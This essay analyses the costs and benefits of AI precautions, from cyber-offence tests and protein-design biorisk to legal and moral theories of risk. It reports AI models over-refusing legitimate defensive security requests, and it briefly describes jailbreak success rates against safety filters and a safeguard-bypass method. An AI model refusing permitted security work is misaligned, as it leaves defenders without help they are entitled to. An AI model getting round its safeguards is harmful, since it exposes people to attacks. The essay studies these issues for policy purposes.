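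The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter most for someone weighing a precaution, because the test shows how dangerous the ability is without them. To learn how much harm OpenAI's safeguards prevent, somebody would have to repeat the test with them on and compare the results.

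Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had published a result about defending software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program will behave in a stated way, and a computer checks every step. This used to take experts years, so hardly anyone did it for ordinary software. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

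Attackers and verifiers do much of the same work. An attacker reads the code, guesses where it might fail and tests the guess. A verifier has to rule out every way the program could fail, and when a proof fails, the reason may be a bug that is as useful to an attacker as it is to the software's maintainer.

The two results come from different companies' models, so they don't show by themselves that one model can do both jobs. But Anthropic has also tested its own models on attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 found bugs in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has since fixed, but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

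The two uses differ only after the model has found the bug, when a defender repairs it and an attacker exploits it. A developer could therefore train a model to find and repair bugs but refuse to build attacks. This would preserve much of the benefit, but not all. Anthropic's records of the bugs it reports include the steps for reproducing each bug and refer to a file that demonstrates it, because a maintainer with a long queue of reports wants evidence that a bug is real. Security firms also attack their clients' networks to test their defenses. The client's permission distinguishes such a firm from a criminal, and the model can't tell from the code whether the client has given it.

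### ESM3 and the limits of protecting only the big version

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues explain in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) that a user can test thousands of variants on a computer in a fraction of the time a laboratory would need. Such models could help scientists develop vaccines and treatments.

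They could also help someone develop a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide such an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgment subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

The combined effect of small advantages at several steps is easy to underestimate. Suppose a group has an independent 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at each of the seven steps, which gives it a 1 in 10 million chance of completing the attack. If a tool doubles its chance at four steps, the overall chance becomes sixteen times as high, or 1 in 625,000. That is still very small, so both groups of researchers could be right, one about the relative increase and the other about the absolute risk.

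EvolutionaryScale lets anyone download the smallest version of ESM3 but offers the two larger versions only through its own online service, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues say that all three versions have the same core functions, although they expect the larger ones to do better on harder tasks. The filters can therefore prevent only the harm that someone could do with a large version but not with the small one. If that difference is slight, the filters prevent little harm even if they work well.

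For the small version, the company instead removed virus sequences and certain toxins from the training data. This makes the model less useful to an attacker, but also to a scientist who wants to design a vaccine against one of those viruses.

European law may not require even this much. The European Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks probably don't apply to ESM3. A law that bases duties on how general a model is can therefore fail to cover a specialized model with a dangerous shared capability.

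### What each precaution separates

Let V be the product's yearly benefit and H the yearly harm it causes. A precaution costs C to run, preserves a share k of the benefit and leaves a share m of the harm. It is worth taking if

(1 − m)H > C + (1 − k)V.

This is the earlier test for a single precaution, with the harm prevented (k) and the benefit forgone (m) written as shares of their totals. A good precaution has k close to 1 and m close to 0, so a company that reports only one of them hasn't shown that its precaution is good. The achievable values depend on how well the precaution separates harmful uses from beneficial ones.

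| Precaution | What it separates | Does it still work once people can download the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Kinds of knowledge | Largely |
| Refusals and output filters | Requests | Poorly |
| Vetted access | Users | No |
| Staged release | Earlier and later dates | Only until the download |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | No |

Developers can filter training data to try to keep a model from learning dangerous things. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. The model's results on general knowledge, code and prose hardly changed. In the notation above,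 k was close to 1, but m was still about two-thirds if the test is a fair measure of danger.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Deep Ignorance*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering out text related to biological threats added less than 1% to the computation used in training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. This matters for models that people can download, because the developer can't control them afterwards. But filtering limits only what a model learns in training, so the developer also needs other safeguards if the model can look things up.

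Data filtering works best for knowledge that honest users seldom need. Few people ask a chatbot how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and most of those with a good reason work in laboratories. In cybersecurity, filtering would remove too much of the benefit, because a model can't repair software if its training data leaves out how software fails.

### Refusals and output filters

Refusals and output filters distinguish between requests, so they can leave most of a model's knowledge available. The best published measurements come from filters that Anthropic built to block questions about weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous answers out of a model. Without the filters, 86% succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. The filters increased the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests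 by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that wrongly refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Anthropic put the extra computation at about 1%. In a million requests, the old filters would have added about 3,800 refusals, while the new ones would wrongly refuse 500. A court that excused a company from using such filters in 2025 because of their cost would have had to reconsider within a year. A finding that a precaution is too expensive should therefore expire after a set time, at least in a field that changes this fast.

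The results are less encouraging in cybersecurity, where good and bad requests look much more alike. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the share that gets through has fallen by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But harm may not have fallen as much, because someone whose request fails may try again or go elsewhere, and the few requests that succeed may be the most harmful.

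Security workers complain that these refusals hinder their work. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) says that restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack, while attackers face no such limits. Bianco works for a company that sells security products, so this claim warrants some caution. *AIがサイバー攻撃調査を拒否？* (Irei, 2026) reports that commercial models mistake legitimate analysis of attacks for malicious activity, and that some security companies have stopped relying on a single model as a result.

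Independent figures support the complaint. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend computer networks. The models refused 43.8% of the requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software. They refused more often when the user claimed to have permission. A cautious model may have reason to discount such a claim, since anyone can make it, but this penalizes honest people for explaining themselves.

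These losses are far larger than the 0.05% in Anthropic's study, but the figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic's is a share of all users' requests and these are shares of requests in a specialist field. If defenders make up 1 in 1,000 users and use a model as much as anyone else, wrongly refusing 40% of their requests adds only 0.04 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The company could therefore report an excellent average even if the model often refused legitimate requests from the people who protect everyone else's computers.

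### Choosing who gets the model and when

If a model can't tell from a request whether the user has permission, the company can check the user instead. Anthropic did this on April 7, 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), the company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's test attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

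Vetting can preserve a much larger share of a model's benefit than of its users. When a browser maker uses the model to repair a flaw, everyone who uses the browser is safer, even people without access to the model. But a small hospital that isn't on the list can't use the model to check its own network. The harm prevented is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that people without access would have made. Vetting also depends on the partners keeping their accounts secure.

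A company can combine vetting with refusals. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Most users avoid these stricter refusals, but whether a legitimate researcher does depends heavily on how accurate the flags are.

Staged release uses time in a similar way. Suppose a company gives a new model to the maintainers of important software three months before releasing it to the public. If they repair most of the serious flaws in that time, attackers will later have fewer to exploit. The delay does little good if the maintainers are too busy to make the repairs or if users don't install them.

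Holding a model back also does little good if attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone can download were about three months behind the frontier on average. On that estimate, holding a model back for a year would mostly harm honest users. Even with a three-month delay, everyone who waits for a model with a useful life of two years loses an eighth of its benefit, less whatever they can get from the previous model in the meantime.

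Withdrawing a model, by contrast, stops its beneficial uses along with the dangerous ones. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company complied by disabling them for all customers, which also stopped Americans from using them for security work. According to Riegler and colleagues, the company understood the order to be a response to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. The government lifted the order on June 30, after its researchers had tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

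Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Riegler and colleagues note that there was no agreed way to measure how much the method added to what people could already do. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, on which a method scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in similar conditions and on a reasonable timescale. Companies have an interest in low scores, but the principle is right, because a precaution prevents only the harm that people couldn't do as easily without the product.

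### Check the claimed benefits

Companies usually measure how much people use a product, because that is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A company that valued its coding assistant by activity could therefore overstate the gain as much as sixfold, if releases are the better measure. Counting releases can also miss real benefits, since programmers may have used the time they saved to do more testing or finish work earlier. A company that wants credit for those benefits can measure them.

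The better method is to trace a claimed benefit as far as possible toward something people want for its own sake. Anthropic (2026) does part of this for the bugs Claude finds in open-source software. Its public tally has separate counts for possible bugs, bugs reviewers have confirmed, bugs the company has reported and bugs maintainers have patched. Suppose Claude suggests 10,000 bugs, reviewers confirm 2,000 and maintainers patch 300. Only the 300 patches have made anyone safer so far, and some of those bugs might never have attracted an attacker. Separate counts don't prevent every error, and in November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported bugs were duplicates.

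Benchmarks have the same weakness. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the British technology ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warn that a high score doesn't necessarily lead to anyone finding and fixing real flaws. Government teams therefore met weekly to search the government's public code with AI.

A company can describe even mathematical proofs too broadly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proofs cover 239 points at which testers feed data into the 123 libraries. They show that, in a mathematical model of one kind of computer, the program won't crash or make certain memory errors on inputs under 64 megabytes. This is a considerable achievement, but it doesn't make the libraries secure against every attack. A court should credit the protection the proofs give and ask how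 much of it reaches the software people actually run.

### When the harm is rare, huge and poorly estimated

All this assumes that someone can estimate H. For a biological attack or the collapse of a power grid, there may be no relevant accidents to count, and experts may disagree by a factor of a hundred.

A decision-maker can start by calculating how likely the disaster would have to be for the precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, a harm of $5 trillion at $5 million per death. Suppose also that a precaution would halve the yearly chance of the attack and cost $200 million a year, including the forgone benefit. The precaution would break even if the yearly chance without it were 1 in 12,500. The decision-maker then only has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

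Now suppose that one expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and another, equally credible, at 1 in 100,000. The average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 2,000, so the precaution prevents around $1.3 billion of expected harm a year. That is five times as much as it would prevent if the chance were 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean of the two estimates. The more pessimistic estimate accounts for almost all of the average, so uncertainty about a huge harm is usually a reason for more precaution.

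This reasoning can let a very doubtful claim settle the decision. If somebody claims that the yearly chance is 1 in 10, and the decision-maker gives the claim only 1% credence, it still adds 1 in 1,000 to the average, which is enough by itself to justify the precaution. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found a more general version of the problem in his work on climate catastrophes. Under some assumptions about how uncertain the worst outcomes are, the expected loss has no upper limit, and the answer depends on where the analyst cuts off the calculation. It seems reasonable to demand that anyone who predicts disaster support their estimate, for example by explaining the steps that would lead to the disaster and giving some evidence about each.

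The stakes may also be extreme on both sides. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule of always avoiding serious risks gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. If restricting a protein model delayed a vaccine in the next natural pandemic, a great many people could die as a result. A company may count that possibility, but it should have to meet the same standard of evidence as the people who fear an attack.

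A clean safety record is weak evidence. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 100, a company would still get through three years without one 97% of the time. The record also comes mostly from weaker models. In the AI Security Institute's tests, AI went from sometimes defeating a weakly defended network in April 2026 to always defeating a well-defended one in December.

When the estimates are this poor, it matters a good deal whether a company can reverse a decision. It can relax a filter or admit more users once it has better evidence, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Suppose that delaying a public download by six months to run tests would cost $100 million in lost benefits. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the tests reveal a danger with an expected harm of $5 billion, and the company would then withhold the model, the delay prevents $250 million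 in harm on average, which is more than it costs.

### When no precaution separates the uses

If a precaution preserves the whole benefit, k is 1 and V drops out of the test, so the product's total value is no reason to omit it. At the other extreme, a precaution may remove benefit and harm in equal shares, for example by making the model worse at everything to do with software. Then k equals m, and the test becomes

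(1 − k)(H − V) > C.

The total value matters a great deal here. Ignoring running costs, if the capability brings $300 million of benefit and causes $100 million of harm, halving its use would sacrifice $150 million of benefit to prevent $50 million of harm, so the company should not restrict it. If the harm were $400 million, halving its use would leave society $50 million better off, but ending it would leave society $100 million better off. Partial restriction is never the best choice in this simple case, so the company has to decide whether to release the capability at all.

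The company may still be able to choose who gets the capability. Suppose security teams account for $120 million of the benefit and $5 million of the harm, verified researchers for $60 million and $10 million, and everyone else for $120 million and $385 million. A general release leaves society $100 million worse off, while a release to the first two groups leaves it $165 million better off. Although the company can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, it can screen users well enough to make the capability worth offering. Most of the people it turns away would be honest, and society would lose the $120 million of benefit from their use.

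A company's claims about benefit and danger must also be consistent. If it says that its model adds little danger because other public models can do almost the same things, then the model also adds little benefit, at least for that capability. If it says the model is valuable because it is far ahead of the others, attackers would gain from that lead too. A company that claims a large added benefit and a small added danger from the same ability has to identify a precaution that reduces the danger while preserving the benefit, and it can hardly ask a court to excuse it from taking that precaution.

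## Ask who gains and who bears the risk

The calculations so far add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. The chatbot filter that prevents eight deaths a year passes by the same margin whether the eight are subscribers who knew the risks, teenagers, or strangers who never opened the app. Most people think it matters who they are. The moral question is whether benefits to many people can justify taking less care to protect someone who doesn't share those benefits.

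### The case for adding everything up

Richard Posner, who later became a federal judge, argued in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972) that American judges had mostly chosen rules that keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low. The Hand formula is the best known of these rules. Hylton (2024) defends this tradition, arguing that it has successfully explained what judges do in the common law of torts. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) that lawmakers should judge legal rules only by their effect on people's well-being and give fairness no weight of its own.

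Their argument is easiest to see when everyone is in the same position. Suppose everyone in a town drives equally often and equally well, so each driver is as likely to cause an accident as to suffer one. Under one liability rule, accidents, precautions and lawsuits cost each driver an average of $100 a year. Under a second rule, which seems fairer, they cost $120. If the town chooses the second rule, every driver is $20 a year worse off on average, and it is hard to say who has been treated more fairly.

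The argument is much weaker when one group gains and another bears the risk, because the fairer rule then makes somebody better off. Economists often reply that the law should maximize the total benefit and leave its distribution to the tax system. But taxes can only move money between broad groups, such as rich and poor, so they can't direct money to the family of a man whom a chatbot user has shot.

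Defenders of the welfare view have a better reply: refusing to weigh benefits against harms also leaves particular people worse off. The filter might refuse to answer a woman whose friend has taken an overdose. If he dies, his death is as real as that of a man killed by a user whom the filter would have stopped. A judge who says that no number of useful answers can justify a death has overlooked the friend, probably because he will never appear in court. Anyone who rejects the welfare view needs a way to account for him.

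### Fletcher on unequal risk

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), Fletcher proposed comparing the risks that the two parties impose on each other. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes the other anything for a collision unless somebody was careless. A plane flying over a house endangers the people inside, who do not endanger the plane. If it crashes into the house, the plane's owner should pay, however well the pilot flew and however useful the flight was. Fletcher's reason is that everyone has a right to "roughly the same degree of security from risk".

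Fletcher accepts that society may need to expose some people to more risk than others, but he wants those exposed to more risk to be compensated if they are injured. One of his examples is *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), in which a captain kept his ship tied to somebody else's dock during a two-day storm. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolish, but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

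Someone could use a chatbot to help attack a man who doesn't use it, and he imposes no comparable risk on its users or its maker. On Fletcher's view, the chatbot's social value could be a reason to let the company keep selling it, but not a reason to deny him compensation. The company might still have an excuse, because Fletcher excuses people who couldn't have known about the danger. One example is a man who honked his horn in thick fog to warn a tug away from the shore. The tug's captain happened to be expecting a signal, so he steered toward the sound and ran aground. An AI company could use this excuse only for a truly novel misuse.

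However, a risk that people share equally can still be unacceptable. Keating (2025) points out in *Reasonableness and Risk* that drivers endanger each other equally whether the speed limit is 55 miles per hour or 100. If everyone had an AI agent that could break into everyone else's computer, people would also endanger each other equally, but everyone would be less safe.

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral basis for Fletcher's test. He argues that two other considerations override it, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. All these tests give the same result for a stranger shot by a chatbot user, but not for the chatbot's own users. A user imposes no comparable risk on the company, so Fletcher's test seems to give her the same claim as the family under the flight path.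 But she chose the chatbot, benefits from it and can stop using it, so Slavny's considerations give her a weaker claim than the family's, which seems right.

### One man's pain and a million viewers

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up small benefits in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching.

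If 100 million viewers would each pay $1 to avoid the interruption, the interruption costs $100 million, far more than any ordinary estimate of the cost of an hour's pain. Cost-benefit analysis therefore seems to favor leaving Jones where he is. Scanlon instead compares individual complaints and doesn't allow the viewers to combine theirs. No viewer who misses fifteen minutes of football has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

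Keating (2019), in *Between absolutism and efficiency*, argues against cost-benefit analysis because it lets trivial interests outweigh urgent ones if there are enough of them. He also concedes that a ban on all such trade-offs can't work for risks, because it would rule out driving, cycling and perhaps even walking. Scanlon agreed, and thought people could build a transmission tower to improve television reception even though some workers would probably get hurt, provided that the builders took precautions and the workers could choose whether to accept the danger. A company that leaves out a reasonable precaution fails the first condition, and the second isn't met for people who don't use the product, because they had no choice about accepting the danger.

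In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits. A serious injury damages a person's ability to do almost anything she might want to do, and few benefits improve that ability as much. Keating therefore holds that only a gain of "comparable value" can justify a significant risk of devastating injury. This is why an ambulance may drive faster than a pizza van, even if the pizzas make a great many people happy.

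Keating defends the feasibility standard found in some American safety statutes, under which a company must reduce a significant risk as far as it can without endangering the long-term health of the activity. Suppose a better filter would prevent $40 million of harm but cost $60 million, including the value of lost answers. The Hand formula wouldn't require it. Under the feasibility standard, the company behind a chatbot worth $1 billion a year would have to install the filter if the risk were significant, because the chatbot could probably survive the expense. A company with a barely viable product might not have to. Social value would then tend to make the duty stricter, because a product that people value highly can usually survive more precautions.

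This view can also take account of the friend who overdosed. Keating discusses *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), in which a power line fell on a telephone wire and the loud noise injured a woman who was on a call. She wanted the company to insulate the line or hang a basket beneath it, but either change could have left fallen lines live and electrocuted people in the street. The court was comparing one danger with another, so it could reject her proposals without putting convenience above safety. In the same way, a judge who gives priority to avoiding harm can give full weight to the answers a filter blocks in medical emergencies and less weight to those it blocks for novelists.

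It is hard to decide how much less. Keating wants objective judgments about which interests are urgent, but officials may disagree about them as much as they do about prices. Priel (2019), in *Do societies prioritize harm prevention?*, disputes that the principle of preventing harm rationally guides the law at all. Priel suspects that people's moral reactions depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as whether they can identify the person in danger. People can picture Jones, but they can't know in advance which eight people a filter would save.

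### Judging a risk before or after anyone is hurt

An AI company choosing its precautions doesn't know who will be in Jones's position. Contractualists, the philosophers who follow Scanlon in asking what people can justify to each other, disagree about how to treat such risks. On the ex ante view, a decision-maker compares people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On the ex post view, the decision-maker bases the comparison on the harm that somebody will actually suffer.

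Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leave them unharmed. About 1,000 children would die if everyone got the second vaccine, but Frick thinks using it is permissible because it gives every child better prospects. He would object if doctors could identify those 1,000 children beforehand, because they would be losing their lives to save other children's legs.

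The same reasoning applies to the filter, which costs $20 million a year, or 20 cents for each of 100 million users if they bear the whole cost. If it would prevent eight deaths a year, each valued at $5 million as before, the total benefit is $40 million no matter who would have died. But the value to each person at risk varies widely.

| Who is at risk | Yearly risk to each person | Value of the filter to each person at risk | Cost to each user |
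|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million users equally | 1 in 12.5 million | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| 150,000 users in crisis | 1 in 18,750 | $267 | 20 cents |
| 400 million people who don't use it | 1 in 50 million | 10 cents | 20 cents |

If the danger falls on all users equally, each user gains more from the filter than she loses. If it falls on users in crisis, each of them has a far stronger claim to the filter than any other user has against it. Their claims would still be stronger if the filter cost every user $10, even though the total, $1 billion, would be twenty-five times the harm it prevents.

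The last row is awkward for the ex ante view. The filter is worth twice what it costs, but each stranger's claim to it is weaker than a single user's claim against it, because the danger is spread over so many people. A company could use this to argue that a tiny risk to hundreds of millions of strangers gives none of them a strong complaint. So a theory meant to protect individuals from the majority can require less care than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

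On the ex post view, the company should install the filter in all three cases, since losing 20 cents is trivial compared with dying. But losing $100 is trivial by comparison too, which means the company would also have to install a filter that cost its users $100 each, or $10 billion in total. The same reasoning seems to rule out air travel. *The Luckless and the Doomed*, a defense of the ex post view, acknowledges that the view seems to prohibit many valuable activities. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with both views and proposes counting the harms people suffer as well as the risks they live with.

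Until philosophers settle this, it seems sensible to treat the ordinary calculation as a minimum. A judge or regulator could require more when a small group, such as the users in crisis, bears most of the risk, but would not accept less just because a risk is spread across many people.

It also matters whether the company knows about the small group. If it never studies its users' conversations, it may believe that everyone faces a risk of 1 in 12.5 million, when 150,000 people face one of 1 in 18,750. Under an ex ante test based on what the company knows, the company could weaken vulnerable users' claims by not looking for those users. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for anyone's ignorance. A rule based on what a reasonable company would have discovered has a similar effect and is easier for a court to apply.

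The ex ante argument can also stop applying once a policy is under way. A lottery that chose people for lethal medical experiments might improve everybody's life expectancy, but few would think it right to experiment on the losers. Frick argues that a policy has to be justifiable to each person at every stage at which someone must act on it. Once a company's software has flagged a particular conversation as a likely suicide, the company is in much the same position as Jones's colleagues, because it is now dealing with a risk to a particular person rather than an anonymous risk spread over 100 million people.

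A company may owe something to a person it harms even when the risk was small and acceptable beforehand. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If victims should be compensated, as Fletcher also thinks, showing that everyone's risk was tiny doesn't settle who should pay for the harm that still occurs.

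### Who gets hurt in the reported incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on who bears the harm. It analyzes 499 reports from two public databases of AI incidents, all involving incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers practiced together on a random tenth of the reports, classified the rest separately and met to resolve disagreements. For each incident, they recorded up to two affected groups, up to two types of harm and every contributing failure. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case.

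Most of the incidents harmed people or organizations that were not using the system. The largest category, autonomy harms, had 178 instances, and all but one affected somebody other than the user. It includes 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft and 69 involving the loss of copyright or similar rights. There were also 46 instances of sexualization, often fake pornography of a real person, and 22 of defamation. Someone used the AI maliciously in 198 incidents, or about 40%.

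The researchers recorded that safety guardrails failed in only 13 incidents and that the tool was vulnerable to adversarial prompts in 19. Perhaps most malicious users didn't need to get around a safeguard because the tool had none that applied. But public reports often leave out such details. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind a fake nude image, it was built on an open-source model, and the developer of such a model can't add a filter to copies people have already downloaded.

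These figures can't show how likely a stranger is to be harmed. Li and colleagues warn that their sample is probably unrepresentative, since newspapers like stories about deepfakes and companies don't have to publish the problems they find. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, may fall mainly on users, but they rarely appear in a database of single events. The researchers finished before the Raine family sued OpenAI, and they recorded only five deaths. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI causes different harms from older AI.

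Li and colleagues also say that the benefits of generative AI go mostly to its users, while other people bear many of the worst harms. Their data can support only the claim about harms, because an incident database doesn't record benefits. It leaves out a patient whose doctor used AI to find the right diagnosis, and somebody whose browser is safer because Claude found a bug. The study is good evidence that non-users bear a large share of the reported harm, but a company can still try to show that non-users also share the gains.

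### The willing user, the vulnerable user and the stranger

An adult programmer who knows that AI makes mistakes uses a coding assistant anyway, and one day it deletes a week of his work. His complaint is weak because he chose the tool, benefited from its speed and could have kept a backup. But his consent covers only the risks he knew about, so it doesn't excuse a company that described the assistant as safer than it was. It also doesn't excuse the company for skipping a precaution that had no downside for him, since he got nothing in return for the extra danger. If the precaution does have a downside for him, the company can offer the assistant with and without it, which makes his choice more genuine. A user can't consent on behalf of other people, though, so his consent matters only for risks to himself.

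For a child or someone in crisis, consent counts for little. A sixteen-year-old may not understand the danger, and a suicidal man may be asking for information he would use to kill himself. But these users may also gain a great deal from a chatbot, for example because they have nobody else to talk to, so shutting them out could hurt the people the precaution is meant to protect. The fairest comparison therefore weighs the benefits and risks within the group. A company should ask whether a safeguard makes lonely teenagers better off, taking into account the conversations they would lose, instead of averaging their risk with the convenience of adult office workers.

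An adult who was well when he signed up and later became suicidal is harder to classify. He consented to ordinary use, and he may now object to the safeguards. One test is what he would have chosen at the start had he known he might become ill. Many people would probably accept some unnecessary helpline messages in exchange for a chatbot that wouldn't help them kill themselves. They might feel differently about one that called the police. These are guesses, but a company could check them by asking its users while they are well.

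Strangers have the strongest complaint because they did not agree to the risk. Tiru Chabba did not, and neither did the Munich publisher whom Google's AI Overview linked to a scam. The company's answer that strangers also benefit from AI weakens their complaint only if the precaution would have reduced their own benefits. If Chabba had used ChatGPT for recipes, he could still have gotten them from a system that alerted someone to likely violence. He would have faced only a small chance of being wrongly flagged and any rise in the price.

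The company's answer could succeed in cybersecurity. Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, but security teams have already used the same model to repair ten other flaws in the hospital's software. If a restriction would have prevented both the attack and the ten repairs, it might have left the hospital worse off. The hospital would then have a weak complaint about the lack of a restriction, although it might still have a good claim to compensation. The company would need to show that hospitals like this one get the repairs, because a small hospital may install them late or not at all.

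Fake pornography offers no benefit that the woman in the picture could share. The malicious user's benefit consists of harming her, and it would be perverse to count his enjoyment as social value. The company can point only to the honest users whom a safeguard would inconvenience, such as artists whose lawful pictures it blocks by mistake. On Keating's view, losing a picture is not comparable to what the woman suffers, so the artists' losses could justify leaving her unprotected only if they were of a different kind or the safeguard were very crude.

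### The Ford Pinto and the mock jurors

Ordinary people's reactions may also be evidence of what companies owe the people they endanger. The best-known case began in 1972, when a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning her thirteen-year-old passenger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The trial judge reduced them to $3.5 million.

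Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of the popular story about the Pinto is wrong. In that story, whose main points MacCoun repeats in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Ford calculated that paying for burned customers would be cheaper than an $11 improvement to each car. Ford's notorious memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered cars and light trucks from all American manufacturers. Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator, and the jury never saw it.

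The memo compared the improvement's cost of about $137 million ($11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles) with about $49.5 million in losses from 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The $200,000 came from the regulator and was far too low by later standards. With the other figures unchanged, the improvement would have been worthwhile at about $690,000 per death. The $5 million used above is an estimate from the early 1990s, equivalent to roughly $1.6 million in 1973. So someone appalled by the memo may be objecting to the price it put on a life rather than to weighing lives against costs.

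In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether a better risk analysis would make jurors more lenient. He began with a 1999 Los Angeles verdict in which a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers were severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. According to Viscusi, the award arose partly because the company had analyzed the risk of fires and the cost of design changes. He recruited almost 500 jury-eligible people, and each read one account of a car accident. The accounts varied in whether the company had carried out a risk analysis and, if so, what kind.

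Jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. Even a sound analysis didn't make such an award less likely. When a company followed the practice of government agencies and put a higher value on life, the jurors increased the penalty. Viscusi thinks they anchored on the company's figure, which pulled their own estimates toward it. If so, a company that values a life at $5 million could pay more in damages than one that values it at $1 million, even though the first company would adopt more safety measures.

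*Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) reports two further experiments in which mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although the size of the awards depended on how the company presented its analysis. Instructions designed to produce efficient awards didn't help, because the jurors either couldn't or wouldn't follow them. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that state judges made fewer errors about risks than jurors did and were less inclined to think that only zero risk is acceptable.

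People reading a short account of an accident differ from a real jury because they hear no witnesses and nobody has to pay what they award. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticized an earlier article by Viscusi and Reid Hastie for drawing conclusions about real juries from this kind of research. But discussion among jurors might not help much. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries and found that deliberation tended to raise awards.

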